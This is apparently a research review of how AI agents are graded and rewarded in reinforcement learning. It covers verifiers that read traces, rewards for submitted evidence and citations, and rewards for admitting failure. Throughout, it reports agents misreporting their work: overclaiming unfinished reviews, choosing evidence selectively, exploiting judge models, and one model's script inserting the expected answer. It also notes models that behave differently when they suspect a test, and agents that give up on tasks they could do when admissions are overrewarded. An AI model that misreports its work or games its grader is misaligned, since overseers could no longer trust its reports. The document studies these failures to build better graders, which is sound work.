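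The comparison included four other verifiers. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, developed Gandalf, an agent that opens the graded agent's files in their original formats and chooses its own checks. Archipelago gives a judging model the files that changed during the run. Agent-as-a-Judge, an earlier system for coding tasks, follows a fixed sequence to find and read evidence. Autorubric, as configured for this test, gives a judging model only the user's request and the agent's final response.

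The main measure is F1 for unmet criteria, which combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of criteria marked unmet that really are unmet. Recall $R$ is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier marks as unmet. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that finds no failures. Dücker and colleagues explain that plain accuracy would be misleading. In their own set of 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks, agents had met 66.3%, so a verifier that approved everything would be 66.3% accurate without catching any failures. On the personal-assistant runs, a verifier that rejected everything would have an F1 of about 0.46, which is a useful baseline.

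The table shows the results when every verifier used GPT-5.6 Sol as its underlying model.

| Verifier | What it inspects besides the final response | F1 | Unmet criteria marked met | Met criteria marked unmet | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | End state and trace | 0.96 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| Gandalf | End state | 0.92 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the end state | 0.92 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
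| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | 131 | 557 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | End state and trace | 0.52 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |

Autorubric's score of 0.65 shows that the final response contains some information about the work, but far too little for reliable grading. The judge approved about one in six of the unmet criteria. More often, it rejected work that the agent had done, presumably because a short response doesn't mention everything. Rewarding agents with this judge's scores would encourage them to describe every step at length, which is the overjustification that Lang and colleagues warn about. The judge saw only the final response here, so the score doesn't measure how well Autorubric works in general. In the tests by Dücker and colleagues, Autorubric read the full trace.

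Access to evidence isn't enough by itself, since Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect both the end state and the trace and still had the lowest score. But access usually helps. In *AJ-Bench*, judges with tools and access to the environment averaged 0.13 higher in F1 than judges that only read text.

SAURON's remaining errors are mostly differences of interpretation. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 disagreements between SAURON and the human graders and found that SAURON had applied the criterion more strictly in 48 of them. For example, it failed a report that gave a billing date as May 22 because the criterion included the year. Only three disagreements concerned what the evidence showed.

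The lead over Gandalf is less certain than it looks in the table. Gandalf is designed to allow for written guidance on a field's conventions, but Sanayei and colleagues ran it without any. In its own developers' tests, Gandalf came first, with an F1 of 0.864 on the banking tasks against 0.852 for the best alternative. A comparison by a third group would be more convincing than either group's results.

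Cost matters more in training than in evaluation because training needs many more verdicts. At about $3 a run, grading 8,000 runs with SAURON would cost roughly $24,000. But with the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as its main model, SAURON graded 100 runs for $7.80 and still reached 0.91. Autorubric never exceeded 0.70 with any of the eight models tested. So reading the evidence with a cheap model was both cheaper and more accurate than judging the response with an expensive one.

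Sanayei and colleagues also tested which parts of SAURON mattered by removing them, using 860 verdicts that included many faults visible only in the trace. F1 fell by 0.15 when SAURON could not read the trace. Removing the separate check of each claim lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. On recorded runs, then, most of the benefit came from access to the trace. The separate check might matter more against an agent that had learned to mislead the investigator, but this experiment did not include one.

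### Planted faults

In a second test, Sanayei and colleagues planted 13 kinds of fault in recorded runs, making 637 pairs of a faulty and a clean version of the same run. One kind is close to an overclaim, because the faulty response claims an action that the agent never took, while the clean response claims one that the trace confirms.

SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Autorubric, which saw only the response, detected 51% and raised false alarms on 68%. When it was also given the full trace, it detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. Gandalf with the full trace detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

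The pairs also show why a grader needs both the trace and the end state. In one kind of fault, a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the end state. Even with the full trace, Autorubric and Gandalf flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones. SAURON and Archipelago separated them perfectly. Archipelago never reads the trace and instead compares the state before and after. Across all 13 kinds of fault, however, it detected 58% of the faults and raised false alarms on 50% of the clean versions. SAURON did worst when the researchers moved a tool call to after the final reply, a fault that Autorubric caught perfectly with the full trace.

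Real errors are harder to find than planted ones. Sanayei and colleagues also used TRAIL, a collection of 148 real traces in which people had marked 841 errors. On the larger part of TRAIL, SAURON found 73% of the places where an error occurred, but identified both the place and the type in only 44% of cases. The best results from the two other verifiers tested were 55% and 25% on these two measures.

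### Why recorded runs are not enough

Sanayei and colleagues did not train any policy on SAURON's verdicts, leaving that to future work. They acknowledge that text an agent writes into its files could still mislead the model-based checks. The agent in their recorded runs had no opportunity to learn what SAURON accepts, whereas a policy trained on its verdicts would.

In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge agreed with the reference models on about 92% of criteria before training and gave undeserved credit on only about 5%. Yet 15–28% of the new credit that the policy earned during training was undeserved. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second counts only new credit, where any errors the policy exploited would be concentrated. But the 5% figure alone would have given a developer little idea how often training would reward a mistake.

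The developer also cannot find these mistakes by studying the rewards more closely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers and can leave the true rate of correct answers undetermined. Detecting these errors requires a separate source of evidence, such as human review of a sample of runs.

### Training with different kinds of grader

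Three training studies from 2026 are relevant to how the choice of grader changes an agent. None compares a verifier with a judge that reads only the final report, and none counts overclaims.

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three graders. They generated 1,000 simulated applications, such as shops and travel sites, and trained agents on about half of them. The first grader was a model that read the trace. The second was a program that compared the database before and after the run and inspected the final answer. The third was a model that received both the trace and the program's findings.

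The researchers then tested the agents on outside benchmarks, so an agent could not score well merely by exploiting its training grader. The table shows results for three model sizes, in billions of parameters, on BFCLv3, which tests tool calls, and tau2-bench, which tests customer service.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Judge with trace | Program checking database | Judge with both |
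|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| 4B, tau2-bench | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| 8B, BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 8B, tau2-bench | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 14B, BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| 14B, tau2-bench | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

The combined grader won every comparison in the table. Neither the judge nor the program was consistently better than the other, and on tau2-bench, training with either one made the largest model worse. Wang, Xu and colleagues say the judge was weak because its verdicts were not tied to changes in the database. The program sometimes marked good work as failed when the simulated application malfunctioned. The combined grader cost only about $1.80 for up to 1,024 runs, but it gave one overall verdict per run, whereas SAURON decided about 26 criteria.

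A grader that judges only content can miss mistakes in an agent's other actions. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a tutoring agent access to a student's files and learning records. When the student asked for an explanation of conditional probability, the agent wrote a good handout and then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile even though the student had submitted no work. Across 180 runs, a judging model approved the teaching content in 169, but only 92 also passed the checks on the records and the order of steps.

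A reward based only on content would have given this agent little to learn from, because nearly every run passed. The researchers instead used

$$R = (1 - C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J)$$

Here $T$ is the share of required changes and readings that the agent completed, $P$ is the share of rules about the order of steps that it followed, and $J$ is a judging model's score for the content. $C$ is 1 if the agent made a forbidden change, such as raising a mastery score without evidence, and 0 otherwise. A forbidden change therefore reduces the reward to zero, however good the handout is.

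After training, weighted success on both content and records rose from 51.5% to 80.7%. The number of runs that failed a required check of the records fell from 63 to 1, while the judge's approval rate for content stayed at 93.9%. The researchers didn't train a copy on the content score alone, so it's unknown how much the verifier contributed. The final test used the same kinds of checks as the training reward, though on newly written tasks.

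The agent learned not to make unwanted profile changes when explaining a topic, and success on those tasks rose from 13 of 30 runs to all 30. Success stayed at 12 of 30 on tasks where it had to diagnose a student's mistake, which required reading the student's history before changing the profile. On simple requests to update a profile, success fell from 6 of 6 to 4 of 6, perhaps because the agent had become too cautious.

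Arunkumar and colleagues could measure a grader's errors exactly, though on a much narrower task. A small model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Its explanation had to name the features that decided the outcome, such as the user's role. The policies were programs with 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute which features mattered. They trained some copies of the model with an exact score based on those features, and others with seven kinds of flawed grader.

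The model began with a true score of 0.731. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. A grader that checked only whether the model had stated the right decision was accurate, but it couldn't teach the model to give the right reasons. The model got full marks from this grader almost at once, so it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps, and its true score ended at 0.714.

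Another grader checked whether the cited features were sufficient to explain the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. In one run, it gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In one explanation, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. A verifier that requires evidence can therefore make an agent worse if it does not penalize extra evidence.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that a test before training could predict which kind of failure would occur. They gave each grader pairs of explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one. The grader that checked only the decision preferred the worse explanation about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The grader that ignored irrelevant features did so 21% of the time, and a judging model did so 9% of the time. Training with the judging model worked as well as training on the exact score, but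 the model only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and the exact method did the rest of the grading.

In the main experiments, generous graders did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of misranking. Generous graders were also worse in a second set of experiments, but the damage was much smaller and the size of the difference was very uncertain. No trained model had more than about 4 billion parameters.

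If the pattern holds for agents, SAURON's tendency to read criteria strictly is the safer kind of error. A developer could test SAURON the same way before training, by giving it pairs of runs in which one agent did the work and the other only claimed to. The test would include only the tricks its designers thought of, so the developer would still need to check samples by other means as the policy changed.

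## Rewards for the evidence an agent gathers

A verifier such as SAURON searches the end state and the trace after every run, which takes a lot of compute during training. Developers can instead make collecting evidence part of the agent's task and base the reward on what the agent submits. The agent can go directly to each change it made and open the relevant screen or file, which may be unavailable by the time grading starts. However, the agent then decides which evidence the grader receives.

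### Submitting proof with the work

In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train agents that operate Android phones. An item of evidence is one action, such as a tap, together with the screen the phone returned. In these experiments, each screen was a structured text description, not an image. When the agent finishes, it writes a short message and lists the numbers of one to three items. Software copies those items from the trace, so the agent can choose its evidence but can't reword it.

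If nothing in the trace proves the result, the agent may take extra actions to produce better evidence. For example, the dialog closes after an agent clicks "Add extension" in a browser, but this doesn't prove that the extension was installed. The agent can look for the new icon in the toolbar and submit a screenshot of it.

The verifier is a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which receives the task, the agent's message and the selected items, but not the rest of the trace. It first decides whether the evidence is relevant to the task. If the agent reports failure, the verifier marks the task as failed without further checks. If the agent reports success, the evidence must show that every requirement was met, and the verifier must assume that anything not shown did not happen. The verifier judges the same evidence three times, and the task counts as complete if at least two verdicts are positive.

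The reward is the sum of four components:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{validity}} + R_{\text{complete}} + R_{\text{concise}}$$

| Component | When it applies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The output breaks the required format | −1.0 |
| Validity | The evidence is relevant to the task | +0.2 |
| Completion | The evidence also proves that the agent succeeded | +0.8 |
| Conciseness | For each item submitted | −λ, a small amount |

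Evidence of failure can also earn the 0.2. If the task was to turn off Wi-Fi and the agent submits a settings screen with Wi-Fi still on, the verifier can reach a confident verdict, which it couldn't do from a screen of the weather app. Cai and colleagues also wanted to encourage agents to find the right part of the phone even when they fail the task. When every attempt fails, the partial reward can give GRPO different scores to compare.

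An agent that fails but submits a relevant screen gets the 0.2 whether it admits the failure or claims success, so the 0.2 does not reward honesty. Before the small deduction for each item, admitting the failure earns 0.2, while claiming success earns $0.2 + 0.8q$ on average, where $q$ is the probability that the verifier accepts the claim. A false claim therefore never earns less than an admission, and it earns more whenever the verifier can be fooled. SmartSnap also instructs the agent never to call a task impossible. It deters false claims only to the extent that its strict check rejects them.

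### Results on Android tasks

Cai and colleagues trained four models on 726 tasks and tested them on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine apps. They first fine-tuned each model on runs in which two larger models completed tasks and submitted evidence, then used reinforcement learning with the reward above. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on AndroidLab's original demonstrations, which contain no evidence. A separate model, GLM4, read the whole trace of each test run and judged whether the run had succeeded.

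| Model | Untrained | Original demonstrations | Demonstrations with evidence | Followed by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The best result matches that of DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model that had no extra training. Imitation accounts for part of the gains of up to 26 points over the untrained models. Reinforcement learning added 6 to 9 points for three of the models and almost nothing for Qwen2.5 7B. Cai and colleagues didn't train a copy with a judge that reads the full trace, so it's unclear how much the submitted evidence contributed. The two sets of demonstrations also came from different sources, which could explain some of the difference between the middle columns.

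During training, agents settled at about 1.5 pieces of evidence per run, which leaves little to grade, and they needed fewer steps. But they began to overfit the 726 training tasks. Their success in a maps app also stayed at or near zero, so learning to provide evidence did not make up for missing knowledge of the app.

### Deciding when the evidence is sufficient

SmartSnap checks the evidence at the end of a run, but an agent can also go wrong earlier by stopping before it has enough evidence for an answer. Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably prevent this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a checked conclusion.

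Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, propose Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), which rewards the decision to continue or answer at every step. They train agents in simulated tasks where the software knows every possible answer and what each action would reveal. After each observation, the software can therefore calculate the exact probability $b$ of each possible answer $\theta$:

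$$b(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta) \prod_s p(o_s \mid \theta, a_{1:s})$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability before the agent has seen anything, and the product is how likely the observations $o_s$ would be after the agent's actions $a_{1:s}$ if $\theta$ were the answer. In these tasks, each observation either rules an answer out or leaves it possible.

The software then calculates how valuable each next action would be. Giving answer $y$ now has the value

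$$Q(y) = \log\big(c(t)\,\varphi\,b(y)\big)$$

where $c(t)$ falls slightly with each step and $\varphi$ measures how reliably the agent names the most probable answer. The value of gathering more evidence is the average value of the agent's best option after the next observation. If $\Delta$ is the value of the best answer minus the value of the best evidence-gathering action, an idealised decision-maker, the "teacher", answers with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau})$. The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply the teacher favours the better option. The agent's reward for action $u$ is the logarithm of the probability $\pi^*$ that the teacher would have chosen it:

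$$R = \log \pi^*(u \mid b)$$

Suppose an object is under one of three cups, and the agent can lift cups before naming one. Let $\varphi = 1$, let each step reduce the value by 0.02, and let $\tau = 0.1$. Naming a cup immediately has a value of $\log(1/3) \approx -1.10$. Lifting cups until the answer is certain takes at most two steps and has a value of about −0.03. The teacher almost always lifts a cup, so the agent's reward is close to 0 for lifting and about −11.8 for guessing. If the first cup is empty, guessing between the other two gets about −7.4. Once only one cup could hold the object, naming it gets the best reward, and lifting another reduces the value by only 0.02.

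A guess gets the same low reward whether or not it is right. Before each action in the experiments, the agent also listed the answers it considered possible, but the main version of the reward did not depend on this list.

### More evidence, but no better reading of it

Sin and colleagues trained three small vision-language models on a set of games called HiddenGames. They tested the models on new games from the same set and on two benchmarks not used in training: Pro-Worlds, a set of visual puzzles, and RoboQuest, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Their method raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Training with GRPO on correct answers alone lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average. A third method, which added a judging model to compare the agent's stated beliefs with the hidden truth, raised accuracy by 7.9 points.

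Sin and colleagues grouped answers by how much evidence the agent had when it answered. They then measured how much of the improvement came from answering with more evidence and how much came from greater accuracy at the same level of evidence. The table combines results from the three models. Evidence was sufficient when one answer had a probability of at least 95% or, in RoboQuest, when the agent had met every evidence requirement.

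| Benchmark | Runs answered with sufficient evidence, before and after | Gain from having more evidence | Gain at the same level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% → 51% | +26.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% → 12% | +15.8 points | −2.8 points |
| RoboQuest | 36% → 74% | +31.8 points | +0.3 points |

The agents improved only by answering later, with more evidence. At the same level of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before training, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate because the trained agents more often misread evidence that settled the question. Individual steps were also no more informative. In Minesweeper, the agents often kept going without learning anything and never gave an answer. The reward explains much of this, since it penalises early answers heavily but scores useful and useless steps almost the same.

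Before training, when the models' own line still listed several possibilities and the evidence was insufficient, they answered anyway on 3–68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so on 0.1–2.2%.

For one model, Sin and colleagues replaced the reward for actions with a reward for accurate lines, which didn't work as well. Accuracy on HiddenGames was no better than without training, and on RoboQuest it fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Rewarding the model for describing the evidence correctly didn't teach it when to stop, so it needed a reward for acting on the evidence.

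### Rewarding sources for each claim

Search and research agents can submit their evidence as citations. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on questions that require several linked facts. Suppose a question asks which university the director of a certain prize-winning film attended. A model first splits it into separate statements: the film won the prize, the person directed the film, and the person attended the university. A judging model then gives credit for a statement only if it passes three checks:

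1. The final response names the people or things involved.
2. The content of the cited pages, as recorded in the trace, supports the statement.
3. Other supported statements connect it to the final answer.

The third check prevents an agent from getting credit for isolated facts. If the agent proves who directed the film but has no source linking that director to the university it names, the fact about the film doesn't count.

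The share of statements that pass is the evidence score $E$. The reward combines it with a score $C$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,C\,\frac{E}{E_{\max}}$$

$E_{\max}$ is the best evidence score among the attempts at the same question. A correct answer without support earns 0.7, the best-supported correct answer can earn 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing, even with many sources. When Zhang and colleagues also rewarded evidence for wrong answers, the smaller model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a hard search benchmark, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%.

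Across four search benchmarks, agents trained with the combined reward had higher average accuracy than agents trained on correct answers alone. With a longer context than in training, the gain was 8.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points for a 30-billion-parameter model. At the training context length, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points.

Support for the answers also improved, but by less. Zhang and colleagues examined questions from BrowseComp that all versions of the larger model could solve. These questions contained 10.1 statements on average, of which 4.5 passed all three checks before reinforcement learning. Training on correct answers alone reduced this to 4.0, while the citation reward raised it to 5.2. Even the agent trained with the citation reward left about half of the statements without a complete chain of evidence.

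The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC*, by Zhu and colleagues, includes a citation term that scores each claim in a long report separately. A judging model decides whether the cited passages are relevant and whether they support the claim fully, partly or not at all. A factual claim that needs a source but has none scores zero. On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 83.9 to 91.5 and citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. Irrelevant sources lower precision, and unsupported claims lower recall. Training used the whole reward, so the citation term may not account for all of the improvement.

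### Selective evidence

An agent that picks its own evidence can mislead a grader without inventing anything. Suppose a phone agent turns Wi-Fi off, accidentally turns it on again, and submits only the earlier screenshot. SmartSnap's verifier gives priority to the later screenshot when two conflict, but this doesn't help if it never receives the later one. Its rule against assuming unseen steps catches claims that lack supporting evidence, but doesn't catch an agent leaving out evidence because it contradicts the claim.

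One counter-measure is to let a verifier search the rest of the record, as Sanayei and colleagues' verifier does, for at least a sample of runs. Developers could use the results of these audits to correct training. In a simple simulation, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* found that a basic correction from audits at first reduced both hacked and correct responses, while a refined version reduced hacked responses and increased correct ones. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for agents that choose their own evidence.

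An agent can also pass verification more easily by making fewer claims. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) studies this problem in an agent whose stated reasons are tested through interventions in its environment. The agent shortened its list of claims when told to, but did not do so in an extensive search under pressure from the verifier.

One defence is to fix the list of statements before training, as Zhang and colleagues' reward does. Leaving out a difficult statement then lowers the score, because the total number of statements stays the same. A reward for the 40-file review could similarly divide the number of files the agent demonstrably opened by 40, rather than by the number it mentioned.

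### Citations that do not support the claim

A working link to a relevant page can make a false claim look well supported. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in reports by 14 models. For the 11 proprietary models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the cited page supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model.

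When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links remained relevant. They suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Rewarding agents only for the number of searches or citations could therefore encourage less reliable reports.

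The exact rates depend on the method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that measured citation accuracy at 78–94%. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, so their method may count some claims as unsupported that the writer never meant the source to cover.

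Zhang et al. and Zhu et al. counter this by comparing each claim with the text of its source when they compute rewards. Both take that text from what the agent's tools returned, so an invented web address provides no support. The comparison still relies on a judging model, and a policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

### Evidence gathered for show

More evidence can also overwhelm a grader. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing simulated environments, reports that during reinforcement learning on search tasks, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the text it submitted. The judging model then began to pass wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the text stopped the exploit.

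Another defence is to limit the amount of evidence. SmartSnap deducts a little for each item, and Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages. But the limit has to suit the task. One screen may prove that Wi-Fi is off, but three tool results can't normally prove that an agent opened 40 files.

Part of the citation term in Zhu and colleagues' reward gives credit for citing at least six retrieved sources and spreading the citations through the report, whether or not they support anything. This part is worth at most 0.08 of a total reward of 1, but GRPO can magnify even that small amount. Giving this credit only for citations that support their claims would remove the incentive to add ones that don't.

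### Tasks whose possible answers cannot be listed

RLVB needs a task with known rules, because the software must calculate how each observation changes the probability of every possible answer. This works for cups and puzzles, but nobody can list every possible finding of a security review or conclusion of a research report. Sin and colleagues say the probabilities for such tasks would have to be estimated. An estimate could bring back the problem of a grader with mistaken beliefs. They also warn that a judge comparing the agent's stated belief with the true answer can reward a lucky guess.

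Another option is to train on tasks with known answers and hope that the habit carries over, and some evidence suggests it does. RLVB's training did not use RoboQuest, which has no exact probabilities, yet accuracy there rose by 14 to 33 points. Zhang and colleagues' citation reward also depends on questions with a known structure, but agents trained with it improved on open-ended research reports. The larger model scored 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench with this reward, compared with 39.3 after training on correct answers alone.

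Developers can also collect the evidence before writing the task. Zhu and colleagues start with a topic, split it into smaller questions, and find documents that answer them. A model then writes both the research question and the rubric from these documents, so each factual criterion has a known source. To test the rubrics, the researchers replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. Rubrics built from the evidence scored the original report higher than the altered one 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics that a model wrote after seeing the question and searching for documents.

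A reward for file review can require evidence that the agent opened every file, because the list of files is known in advance even though no one knows what defects they contain.

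## Rewards for admitting failure

An agent that can't finish a task, or stops early, still has to write a final report, where it can admit the gap or hide it. Training favours admitting the gap only if that earns more reward than hiding it. Developers can reward admissions in the final report, or they can request a second report afterwards and reward it only for honesty.

### What an admission should be worth

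A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the size of the reward for admitting failure. Suppose an accepted report earns the agent 1 and an admission earns $a$. Doing the work reduces its reward by $c$, for instance because training penalises long runs. The grader catches a false claim with probability $d$, in which case the agent gets $-p$ instead of 1.

| What the agent does | Average reward | With $c = 0.3$, $a = 0.2$, $p = 1$, $d = 0.3$ |
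|---|---|---|
| Does the work and reports it | $1 - c$ | 0.7 |
| Admits that it didn't do the work | $a$ | 0.2 |
| Claims work it didn't do | $1 - d(1 + p)$ | 0.4 |

With these numbers, the agent does the work when it can. When it can't, it overclaims, because a false claim earns 0.4 and an admission only 0.2. Raising $a$ to 0.5 fixes this. But if $a$ goes above 0.7, an admission also earns more than finished work, and the agent learns to give up on tasks it could do. The reward for an admission therefore has to satisfy

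$$1 - d(1 + p) < a < 1 - c$$

Such a value exists only if $c < d(1 + p)$. Suppose a 40-file review is so tedious that $c$ is 0.7. Finished work earns 0.3, less than the 0.4 for an overclaim, so no reward for admissions can get the agent to open all the files. The developer has to lower the expected reward for false claims by catching more than 35% of them or by increasing the penalty for those it catches.

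If the grader never catches false claims, the agent will prefer to admit failure only when an admission earns more reward than finished work. If the grader catches 90% of them, a false claim earns −0.8 on average, so the agent prefers to admit failure even when an admission earns zero. Rewarding admissions can't replace a verifier, and a good verifier reduces the reward needed for admissions.

An agent often doesn't know at the start whether it can succeed. If it succeeds with probability $s$ and admits failure otherwise, trying earns an average reward of $s + (1 - s)a - c$, which is better than giving up at once only if $s(1 - a) > c$. With $a = 0.5$, the agent tries only tasks on which it has more than a 60% chance of success. With $a = 0.41$, a 51% chance is enough, and admitting failure still earns more than overclaiming. Rewarding admissions more than necessary makes the agent give up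 on more tasks, starting with the hardest.

An agent can also leave a gap out of its report without stating anything false. Suppose the grader notices the gap 30% of the time and gives the report 0, rather than the −1 it gives for a false statement. The other 70% of the time, the report scores 1, the same as finished work. Omitting the gap then averages 0.7, compared with 0.5 for admitting it. A grader that punishes false statements but doesn't punish omissions could therefore teach agents to leave gaps out.

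### Training on impossible tasks

A developer can reward agents for admitting failure on tasks known to be impossible, which reduces the risk of teaching them to give up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company did this for GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The tasks were wholly or partly impossible. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access or a workload too large to complete. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool the agent needed or made it return errors, or removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

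OpenAI then compared the model with o3, its predecessor, on tests of the same kinds.

| Share of responses classified as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The coding tests contained 11 types of obstacle, and the newer model was less deceptive on 10 of them. It improved less on AbstentionBench, which other researchers built to test models on unanswerable and badly posed questions. The share of these questions that the model recognised as unanswerable rose from 44% to 53%. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the model learned most about the situations OpenAI had trained it on. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the training on impossible tasks may not account for the whole improvement.

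Deception also became less common in ordinary use. OpenAI used a monitor to check the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, in a large sample of real conversations. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking. On OpenAI's test set, about 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive responses.

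For long file reviews, however, Smyth and colleagues counted 93.6% of the GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews as misleading, even though these models came out almost a year after GPT-5. Of all the incomplete reviews, 48.4% made an explicit false claim and 45.2% did not mention that they were incomplete.

The way OpenAI rewarded admissions might explain part of this. If an admission earns a reward only when the task is impossible, an agent that stops partway through a feasible review gains nothing by admitting it. A grader that punishes false statements more than silence could also explain the large number of omissions. Both explanations are guesses, since OpenAI hasn't published how its graders scored admissions on feasible tasks.

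OpenAI's own record for these models is mixed. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and used a model to label the results. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent what work it had completed. When OpenAI checked the simulation against real GPT-5.5 traffic, the estimated rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error.

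GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in some of the situations that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to handle. In tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, the model sometimes noted in its reasoning that its tools weren't available, and even planned to say so, but then presented unverified work as completed in its final response. In one case inside OpenAI, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script had simply inserted the expected answer.

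According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, with both models at their highest reasoning effort. When a search tool was unavailable, Astra failed to mention this a tenth as often as Sol. OpenAI changed many parts of training for Astra, from the pretraining data to the grading, so these ratios don't measure the effect of any reward for admitting failure.

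Astra may also behave better because it suspects a test. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research tested a near-final version and found such signs in about half of its samples at the highest effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

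### Rewarding "I don't know"

Admitting ignorance is a simpler version of admitting unfinished work. Developers often give a model +1 for answering a factual question correctly and −1 for anything else. "I don't know" then scores as badly as a wrong answer, so the model always does at least as well by guessing.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead used three reward values: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $q$ gets an average reward of $2q - 1$ by answering, so it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Developers can adjust this threshold by changing the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of $p$, answering gives a higher average reward than "I don't know" when $q > p/(1 + p)$, so a penalty of 3 would make the model answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

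The researchers trained with GRPO. If a group of attempts at one question contains more wrong answers than right ones, its average score is below zero, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, "I don't know" becomes less likely. If the reward had only two values, wrong answers and admissions would both score −1, and the model would learn nothing from a group made up only of those.

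The table gives averages over four question-answering benchmarks on which the models could read retrieved documents.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two values | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three values | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
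| Qwen2.5 7B, two values | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three values | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The two-valued reward nearly eliminated admissions. Compared with it, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's right answers by 7.8 points and its wrong answers by 28.9 points. Qwen's right answers fell by 10.3 points and its wrong answers by 35.5. In both cases, the exchange is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about 30% as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true of medical advice but may not be true of a quiz.

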